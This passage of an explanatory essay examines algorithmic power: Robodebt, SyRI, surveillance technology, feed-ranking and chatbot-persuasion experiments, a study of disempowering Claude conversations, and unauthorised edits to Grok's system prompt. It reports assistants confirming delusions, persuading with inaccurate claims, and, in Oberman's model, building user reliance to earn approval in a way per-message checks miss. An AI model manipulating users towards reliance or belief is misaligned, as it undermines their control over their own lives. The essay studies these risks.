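Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people with much simpler software. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings welfare recipients had declared with the earnings employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but employers reported a total for a longer period, often a year. The software divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

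Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that the government overpaid the student by A$200 in each fortnight on benefits. The student owes nothing but gets a bill for A$2,600, plus a 10% penalty. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the later public inquiry, pointed out in an article for Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

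The department let people explain the difference, but it had reversed the burden of proof, according to the inquiry's report, which Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes. Compliance officers used to examine a file, talk to the recipient and, if necessary, get information from the employer before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. If they didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, the software used the average and the department demanded the money.

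The expected savings depended on removing the officers. They had been reviewing about 20,000 files for each year of tax data. The new scheme started with 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old rate. A department employee told a journalist in January 2017 that staff weren't allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already provided.

According to the final figures in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It took money from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide, and the settlement compensates people close to them if the debt contributed materially to the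 death.

In late 2014, government lawyers warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. A pilot suggested that 60% of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials hid the earlier legal advice.

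The government could easily have switched Robodebt off, because it owned the system and could have gone back to the old procedure. It would have had to give up the savings, however. The ministers and officials in charge kept effective control throughout. Cabinet had the formal authority to approve the scheme but had received a misleading description of it. Recipients could no longer ensure that what they declared would count, even when the declarations were correct.

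Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it on other people. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) describes the test case of Deanna Amato, who went to the Federal Court after the government seized her tax refund. On 25 November 2019, the government conceded that averaging, the penalty and the seizure had all been unlawful in her case. It agreed to pay her A$92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid.

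The scheme ended that month. The government had promised that the package that included it would save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the government had to repay almost everything it had collected, paid about A$112 million in a first settlement, and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more in a second, which the court approved in June 2026. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the welfare agency design its processes mainly around the people it serves.

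### Why the court stopped SyRI

SyRI looks more sophisticated than Robodebt, but a match in SyRI had a weaker immediate effect:

| | Robodebt | SyRI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Earnings divided evenly among fortnights | Points for risk indicators, with a cut-off |
| Result of a match | A debt, unless the person disproved it | A possible investigation |
| Human check before that result | Mostly none | Analysts at the inspectorate |
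| Individual notice | A request to explain the difference | None required |
| What ended it | Government's concession in a test case, November 2019 | Court ruling, February 2020 |

The Hague District Court accepted that the Dutch state had a good reason to look for fraud and could use new technology to do it. The state estimated welfare fraud alone at €500 million to €1 billion, but that figure doesn't measure how much SyRI found. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results. The court answered that human rights law didn't require proof of effectiveness in advance, so it did not decide whether the system worked.

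The court ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life and had no binding effect, because nobody outside the government could check the system. The state said its inspectorate had validated the indicators, but the court couldn't confirm this or tell whether the model was picking out people because they were poor or had an immigrant background. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that Rotterdam and several other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019, and that the government didn't appeal.

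The court saw no sign of deep learning in SyRI, and the state described it as a simple decision tree. Robodebt mostly divided annual income evenly across fortnights. A more advanced model might have estimated the student's fortnightly income better, but the estimate still wouldn't have been evidence of a debt. Amato's lawyers might also have found such a model harder to challenge than Robodebt's averaging, because anyone can see what is wrong with spreading six months' pay over a year.

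### The falling cost of watching everyone

Robodebt processed tables of numbers, but until recently, governments that collected conversations, letters or video needed people to listen, read or watch. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, and still couldn't follow everyone. In most countries, the police could store far more than they could examine, which protected people they had no particular reason to suspect.

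LLMs weaken that protection because they can sort ordinary language by meaning. Suppose a city's million residents each send 50 messages a day. At five seconds a message, reading them all would take about 8,700 people working eight-hour shifts. If a message averages 50 tokens (the short pieces of text that LLMs process), the residents send 2.5 billion tokens a day. At ten cents per million tokens, a price that small models reached in 2025, the input would cost about $250 a day. The police could also search old messages for something new, such as who had complained about the mayor, without paying anyone to reread them.

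Acting on the results still takes a lot of staff time if the police check them properly. Suppose 500 of the 50 million messages discuss a real crime, and the model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless message in a thousand. It would flag 450 real cases and about 50,000 harmless messages, so about 99% of the flags would be wrong. Checking each flag for one minute would take about 105 people a full eight-hour shift. A police force that wants to solve crimes has to staff those checks or raise the cut-off and miss more crimes, but a government that mainly wants to frighten its critics may not mind the mistakes.

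Some of the public evidence that LLMs are used in mass surveillance comes from the companies that sell them. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool meant to search Western social media for calls to protest against China. In October 2025, it described other accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked for help planning similar systems. One proposed system would compare travel bookings with police records to give warnings about Uyghurs. These reports show what people wanted to build, but OpenAI couldn't see whether the tools worked or how widely they were used. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't appear in such reports. In the United States, the possible use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance became part of a dispute between Anthropic and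 the Pentagon in 2026.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is much better evidence for the effect of an older kind of AI, facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They identified 7,837 Chinese firms that made facial-recognition AI and looked at what local police and security agencies bought from them. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

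Agencies bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area below the level of a province) rose by one standard deviation, or roughly 18 events, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts.

Some third factor, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers counted only unrest that the weather could predict. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can change the chance of a local protest, but it has no obvious direct connection with the police budget. With this method, they found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

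They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading. The researchers instead checked whether weather that usually favours unrest had a smaller effect in places that already had more facial recognition. An additional standard deviation of AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. When they measured AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, probably because someone still had to recognise the faces.

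The estimated reduction is a quarter, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI in a place is under people's control, so places with more of it could differ in other ways. Beraja and colleagues found no comparable effect on unrest from AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments. Censorship could also distort the result, because police who suppress protests may also suppress news of them. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are, but this only partly addresses the concern.

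Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later and put more of the new ones in desk jobs, so a ruler may need fewer people to enforce orders. Suppliers also benefited. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, and many were for commercial customers. Better products could then attract more police contracts. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

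Facial recognition also helps police find wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, though arrests aren't convictions and the police might have found some of these people anyway. The force also reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces, which is very few, although eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. In London, an officer compares the match with the person and can talk to them before making an arrest, so someone wrongly flagged has a chance to show who they are.

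### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has been linking most of the same steps as SyRI, which was used in only a few neighbourhoods. In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to arrest, tracking people who leave the country, and managing cases through to deportation. In January 2026, the technology news site 404 Media described a user guide for another Palantir tool, ELITE, which maps possible targets, opens a file on each one, and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. ELITE's sources include data from the US health department, which people provided for other reasons.

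The score estimates whether someone lives at an address, so a high one doesn't show that the person has broken the law, but it can still influence which streets agents visit. If agents concentrate on streets with many high-scoring addresses, they will also meet more of the neighbours, and arresting any of them could make the area look like a better target next time. Ensign and colleagues' correction would require ICE to record how often agents visited each area, including visits that led to no arrest.

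ICE agents also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government photographs. In 2025, Congressman Bennie Thompson told 404 Media that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. By his account, an agent could ignore even a birth certificate if the app indicated that the holder was not a citizen. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that agents had scanned a woman twice and the app had returned two different names, both wrong. If agents treat a wrong match as definitive, a person can't correct it on the street with their documents and may have to argue their case from detention.

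## Feeds, search and chatbots: choosing what people see

People reading a social media feed can't see which posts the software left out, so they can't spot its mistakes the way a person can immediately tell that a police app has misidentified them. A company sets the rules for selecting posts, and software applies them to millions of people without anyone approving the results first. Readers keep the formal authority to decide what to think about the posts they see. The important questions are how far the people who set the rules can change what others believe and do, and whether the change can be undone.

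### How a feed ranks posts

A feed such as the "For you" tab on X first collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and from others the user might like. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, hide it or react in other ways. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest scores first.

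Suppose there are two posts about a town's budget, one a news report and the other an angry complaint:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as much as a like | Score if a reply counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Angry complaint | 4% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The order reverses once a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes, even though the posts and the user's tastes stay the same. In the weights that Twitter, now X, published in 2023, a reply counted for 27 likes. An engineer can change that number for every user at once, and a user who sees the complaint first can't tell which weights produced that order.

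The predictions also depend on earlier rankings, because the company can record reactions only to posts it has shown. Programs that direct police patrols have the same problem when the patrols find crime only where the program sends them.

### From a list of sources to one answer

A search engine ranks pages too, but it shows the user several publishers side by side. A chatbot with access to the web runs the searches, reads some of the pages and writes one answer, so the reader no longer has to decide which sources to believe or how to combine them. If three pages put the size of a protest at 5,000 and a fourth puts it at 50,000, anyone who opens all four will see the disagreement, but a chatbot that answers "about 5,000" has chosen between the figures without showing that they differ.

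Links to sources help only if people open them. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey across 27 countries and territories, 4% of people said they always or often click through to the original source from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because it includes people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% do, and more than four in ten of them say they always or often click through. People may, however, exaggerate how often they check.

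One advantage of chatbots over feeds is that users can question them. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions. A third ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, so they may be using the same system both to get an answer and to evaluate the evidence for it.

### How many people get news from AI

The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report (2026) draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), 54% used social media and video networks for news, 52% used television, and 51% used news organisations' own websites and apps. Social and video networks had never come top before. Software that ranks posts therefore already affects the news about half of these people see.

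Chatbots are a much less common source of news. The share of people who get news from them every week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but only 1% call them their main source. Use is higher among the youngest adults (17%) than the oldest (5%), and Press Gazette notes that it isn't rising in Britain or the United States.

These figures leave out people who ask a chatbot about things they wouldn't call news, such as a medical symptom or a quarrel with their partner. Overall use is far higher. In six countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed separately, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

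### Experiments on feeds

The largest early experiments on changing people's feeds took place during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but after three months the researchers could detect no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

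The experiment tested only what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed stop using it, though many people took the result as evidence that ranking matters less than critics feared. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the ranked feed off and turning it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had already been using the ranked feed, which was the default.

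Switching to the chronological feed again had no detectable effect on attitudes, although these users saw more posts from news organisations. Switching to the ranked feed did have an effect. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
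- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations accounted for 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, while political activists accounted for 22% and 27%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. People who switched to the ranked feed then began to follow more conservative activists. Following an account also puts its posts in the chronological feed, so switching back wouldn't remove them. By the end, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their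 chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

Users can switch feeds with one click, but the ranked feed has already influenced whom they follow. This may explain why turning the ranking off did so little, both on X and in the Meta study. A small sample probably doesn't explain the result on X, since the part of the experiment that tested switching off had about three times as many participants as the other part.

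But the two halves involved different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and more likely to have been to college, and they may have differed in ways nobody measured. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for the measured differences and got similar results. A stronger test would move the same people to the ranked feed and then back. Seven weeks may also be too short to undo the effects of years of following accounts the feed suggested.

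In another experiment on X, a 2025 study cited by Gauthier and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts with anti-democratic or hostile partisan content up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers didn't need X's permission, and the result shows that reordering posts can affect attitudes even when people stay on the ranked feed.

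| Experiment | What changed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking off | Different mix of political content | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Ranking off | More posts from news organisations | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Ranking on | More conservative content | More conservative on policy and current events |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down | More or less hostility, by design | About two points on feelings towards the other party |

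None of this shows that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted the feed to favour conservatives. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured them in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. The ranked feed also favours popular posts. On average, the posts it showed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. A company that ranked posts only to keep people on the site longer could have shifted their opinions by accident.

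### Chatbots that try to persuade

A chatbot can write a new argument in reply to whatever the user has just said, while a feed can only choose among posts that people or programs have already written. Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how well chatbots persuade people about politics.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation had seven and lasted nine minutes.

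A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about nine points compared with a control group, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by about six. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or three to four points.

The researchers found that giving a chatbot personal information about the user made it only about half a point more persuasive. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Persuasion also increased when the model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the most persuasive. With this method, a small open model that could run on a laptop matched or beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore use a persuasive chatbot without the largest AI companies' permission.

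Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The false claims may not be what persuades people, though, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Pressure to produce many claims may lead to more mistakes.

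In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real elections. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), and later about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland (Scientific American). They randomly matched each person with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. In the United States, the chatbots moved support by two or three points out of 100, which is more than the average effect of political advertising, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). About a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Likely Trump voters, for example, moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes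 with a pro-Harris chatbot (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025).

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote that day. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding effects were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki in Poland. These figures compare people whom chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so the effect of talking to one chatbot rather than none would be smaller.

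Here too, when the researchers told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, it was less persuasive, raising the share of people planning to vote for him by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be factual.

In a US study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result for tailoring roughly agrees with the half-point gain in the British experiments. Those experiments did find an advantage for conversation, and their evidence is probably stronger because many more people took part, but the US study is a reason not to assume that the advantage holds everywhere.

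The larger uncertainty is whether people would talk to such a chatbot outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would choose a long, fact-filled political argument. If one voter in twenty had a conversation with the chatbot, and this raised a candidate's support among those voters by three points, the candidate's overall share would rise by only 0.15 points, and most of that would fade within a month. If half of voters asked the same assistant about the election, with a similar effect, the gain would be 1.5 points, enough to decide a close race. The assistant's owner could do this by altering its answers, without running a campaign. But participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and neither study shows how people respond to a slant they don't expect.

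### What happens in ordinary conversations

People also ask assistants about their health, work and relationships, usually without anyone trying to persuade them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm to users' control over their own lives in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team came from the University of Toronto, the ACS Research Group and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

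Under one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince the person that the land is scrub, pressure them into putting jobs ahead of nature when they care more about nature, or write a public comment that doesn't express their view.

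Taking advice doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. As an example of a loss that doesn't count, Sharma and colleagues describe someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe type was the potential to distort beliefs, such as by confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though still more common than one in 10,000.

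The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with 5% on health and under 1% on software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so an average over all conversations understates how often the problem arises when people discuss their private lives.

Some transcripts showed that harm had probably occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These users often complained, "it wasn't me". These counts exclude anyone who regretted something later without telling Claude.

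The counts could also be too high. The AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but by that measure, rating a moderate case as severe still counts as agreement. When only one conversation in 1,300 gets the most serious rating, a few mistakes among the others could change the total a lot. Sharma and colleagues say their figures aren't precise estimates. Even so, at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

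Users tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. So were those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. A company that trained its assistant to maximise thumbs-up ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such responses.

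These problems also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause may be a change in the assistant, in who rates conversations, or in what those people are willing to confide. The data can't separate these explanations.

### How free choices can add up to a loss of control

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see habits that develop over months. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models such a habit mathematically. The AI in the model can only give advice, and people often assume such an AI is safe because anyone can ignore what it says.

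Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places and is free to ignore any instruction, but has lost the habit of doing so.

In each round of the model, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. Reliance is the share of rounds in which they follow it. Engaging or flattering messages increase reliance, which may fade when those messages stop. Oberman measures the person's power by the result they could still guarantee if the adviser gave the worst possible advice.

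In the simplest case, a person chooses between a hard task that they value and an easy one that they don't. Without the assistant, they do the hard task every time, but the assistant recommends the easy one. If their reliance on the assistant has reached 40%, they can count on doing the hard task only 60% of the time, even though they want the same thing as before and nobody forces them.

This can happen even if the assistant has no goal of taking control. Its reward is the user's approval, and people who rely on it more also approve more. In Oberman's numbers, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units because it is slightly less helpful. Starting from zero, it raises reliance by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Approval is worth 5% less for each round it is delayed. In a 15-round session, the first such message adds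 a discounted total of 0.097 units in later rounds, which is too little to make up for the initial loss, but in a 16-round session it adds 0.102 units, which is enough.

If the sessions never end and reliance never fades, the assistant's best strategy with these numbers is to send 64 such messages in a row and then stop, when reliance is about 47%. A safety check on each message wouldn't prevent this, because no single message raises reliance much. A fixed cap on reliance would limit how much control the person could lose. Erasing the assistant's influence often enough, for instance by wiping its memory, would remove its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure would undo what the person had already done on the assistant's advice.

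The model shows that this kind of loss is possible, but not how often it happens, because Oberman chose the numbers for illustration. More seriously, people in the model don't rely on advice any less when it turns out badly. A driver who kept arriving late would probably start checking the route again. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road. The model is most convincing where bad advice is hard to recognise afterwards. Someone who ends a friendship because an assistant called the friend toxic may never learn whether that was a mistake.

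### Can people look after themselves?

Defenders of feeds and chatbots can reply that people choose to use them, discount bad advice, and can stop using them. A newspaper also selects what its readers see, and few people think it controls them.

The evidence falls far short of showing that feeds, search and chatbots already control what most people think. According to the Reuters Institute, only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, though 44% of those who use them do. Seven weeks of X's ranked feed didn't change users' party affiliation on average. Most of a persuasive chatbot's effect was gone after a month, and fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations showed the most serious distortion.

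But choosing a tool is weaker evidence of control than it seems. Three-quarters of the X users were on the ranked feed, which was the default. People choose a chatbot more deliberately, but the thumbs-up ratings show that they can like a conversation that gave them a false belief. Their approval is much better evidence that they enjoyed the conversation than that it helped them get what they wanted.

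People do discount some AI advice. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft with AI help rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but they could compare the advice with a picture. A voter who hears 20 factual claims in nine minutes can't check them all, and the chatbot that made up information persuaded people about as well as the one that didn't. Knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade them doesn't fully protect people either, since voters in the election experiments knew this and their views still shifted.

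Nobody has to keep using a feed or an assistant, but stopping may not restore a person's earlier views or choices. On X, people who switched to the chronological feed would still see the accounts they had already started to follow. Leaving the platform completely may do more. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. Someone who stops using a chatbot can't unsend earlier messages.

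A feed is also harder to scrutinise than a newspaper. Anyone can read a newspaper's front page and criticise it the same morning, but each user of a feed sees a different page, so critics need an experiment to learn what the ranking does. Gauthier and colleagues could run theirs without X's help because X let users choose between two feeds. They tested the summer 2023 feed and published the results in February 2026. A platform can change its ranking at any time without telling researchers, so by the time the public learns what one version did, the company may have replaced it.

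## Who can change, direct or switch off the system

A platform that can change its feed for everyone overnight still depends on other companies for chips and data centres, and a supplier or a government may be able to cut these off. The company name that users see is therefore a poor guide to who controls an AI system.

### A map of control

An AI system has roughly six layers: the chips, the cloud company that rents out computing power, the AI model, the application built on the model, the data it reads, and the operator who acts on the results. For each layer, an investigator can ask who can change how it behaves, who can see the change, who can withdraw the layer, and who can forbid its withdrawal.

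Suppose that in June 2026 a British bank has an assistant that reads loan applications and recommends decisions. A software company sells the assistant, which runs on an American cloud and relies on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's two most advanced models at the time. The map might look like this:

| Layer | Who can alter it | Who can see the change | Who can withdraw it | Who can forbid withdrawal |
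|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip maker, through software updates | Cloud company | Maker or US government can stop new sales, but not easily recall installed chips | Probably nobody |
| Cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company; customers if the service slows or stops | Cloud company | A court, if the contract requires notice |
| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic; others only by testing | Anthropic, or the US government by ordering it to | A court, if it acts in time |
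| Application | Software company | Software company; the bank if its contract gives it access | Software company | A court, if the contract requires notice |
| Data | Credit agency | The agency; applicants who ask for their file | Credit agency | A court, if the contract requires notice |
| Operator | The bank, which sets the cut-off score | Bank staff; regulators who ask | The bank | Usually nobody |

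The bank has formal authority over every loan, but outsiders can alter the assistant at five of the six layers. The bank's staff will notice the same morning if a supplier withdraws the model, but they may not notice for months if a supplier's update makes the assistant refuse 3% more applicants.

Many firms can't say who sees a change to the AI systems they use. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 34% of firms named limited transparency into outside AI systems as a major constraint on using them, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A bank can check its own record of who sees changes by asking each supplier when it last changed something, then finding out when the bank's staff learned of it.

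### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share held by the three largest suppliers. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. According to DIGIT, the top three had 79% of cloud and computing relationships in 2026. Some of this rise may be due to differences between the surveys, since different firms answered them and the categories may not match exactly.

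Firms came to rely more on outside AI systems. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms considered most important to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53%.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These figures overlap because a firm can use several suppliers, so they can't be compared with the 44% from 2024. A firm with two suppliers may be able to switch between them, or it may use each for a different job and have no replacement for either.

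A top-three share also doesn't show how the three compare with each other. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the suppliers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose the top three have 79% of a market and seven small suppliers have 3% each. If the top three have 27%, 26% and 26%, the index is 2,144. If they have 70%, 5% and 4%, it is 5,004, and one company could disrupt most of the market by itself.

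Both measures can miss a supplier that sits beneath the others. Suppose ten banks buy assistants from five software companies, with two banks each. Four of those companies use the same model and the fifth uses a different one, but both models run on one cloud:

| Layer | Suppliers | Banks that rely on the largest | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 5 | 2 of 10 | 2,000 |
| Model | 2 | 8 of 10 | 6,800 |
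| Cloud | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10,000 |

A regulator can measure concentration by the largest share of banks whose assistants a single decision at any layer could stop or alter, which here is 100%. This is more useful than asking the banks only who sold them the assistant, which would show five equal competitors. To calculate the share, the regulator also needs to question the software companies, because a bank may not know which model its assistant uses.

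A bank that divides its work among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has some protection if one company fails, but none against a US government order that covers all three, because they are all American. In the Cambridge survey, 15% of firms used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which would expose them to a different government.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that AI was making the financial system more interconnected through shared technologies and providers. British regulators had already started to supervise large cloud companies directly, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026).

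### Changing Grok's instructions

A chatbot's operator can change its behaviour for every user by editing the system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This takes minutes and requires no retraining. Elon Musk's company xAI did it several times in 2025 with its chatbot Grok, which answers questions on X.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. That day, Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt got around xAI's review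 process, and that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. So for some hours, a person without the right to change Grok apparently had more control over it than the people who were supposed to approve changes. xAI promised stricter reviews and said it would publish its prompts.

Musk intervened openly in July. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his concerns (WUSF, 2025). That month, xAI also told Grok to assume that some media information was biased (Fortune, 2025).

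The New York Times tried to measure the overall effect by asking Grok 41 political questions, using the prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Another instruction, to be "politically incorrect", helped to push answers to the right. Some of the interventions led to offensive statements and had to be reversed.

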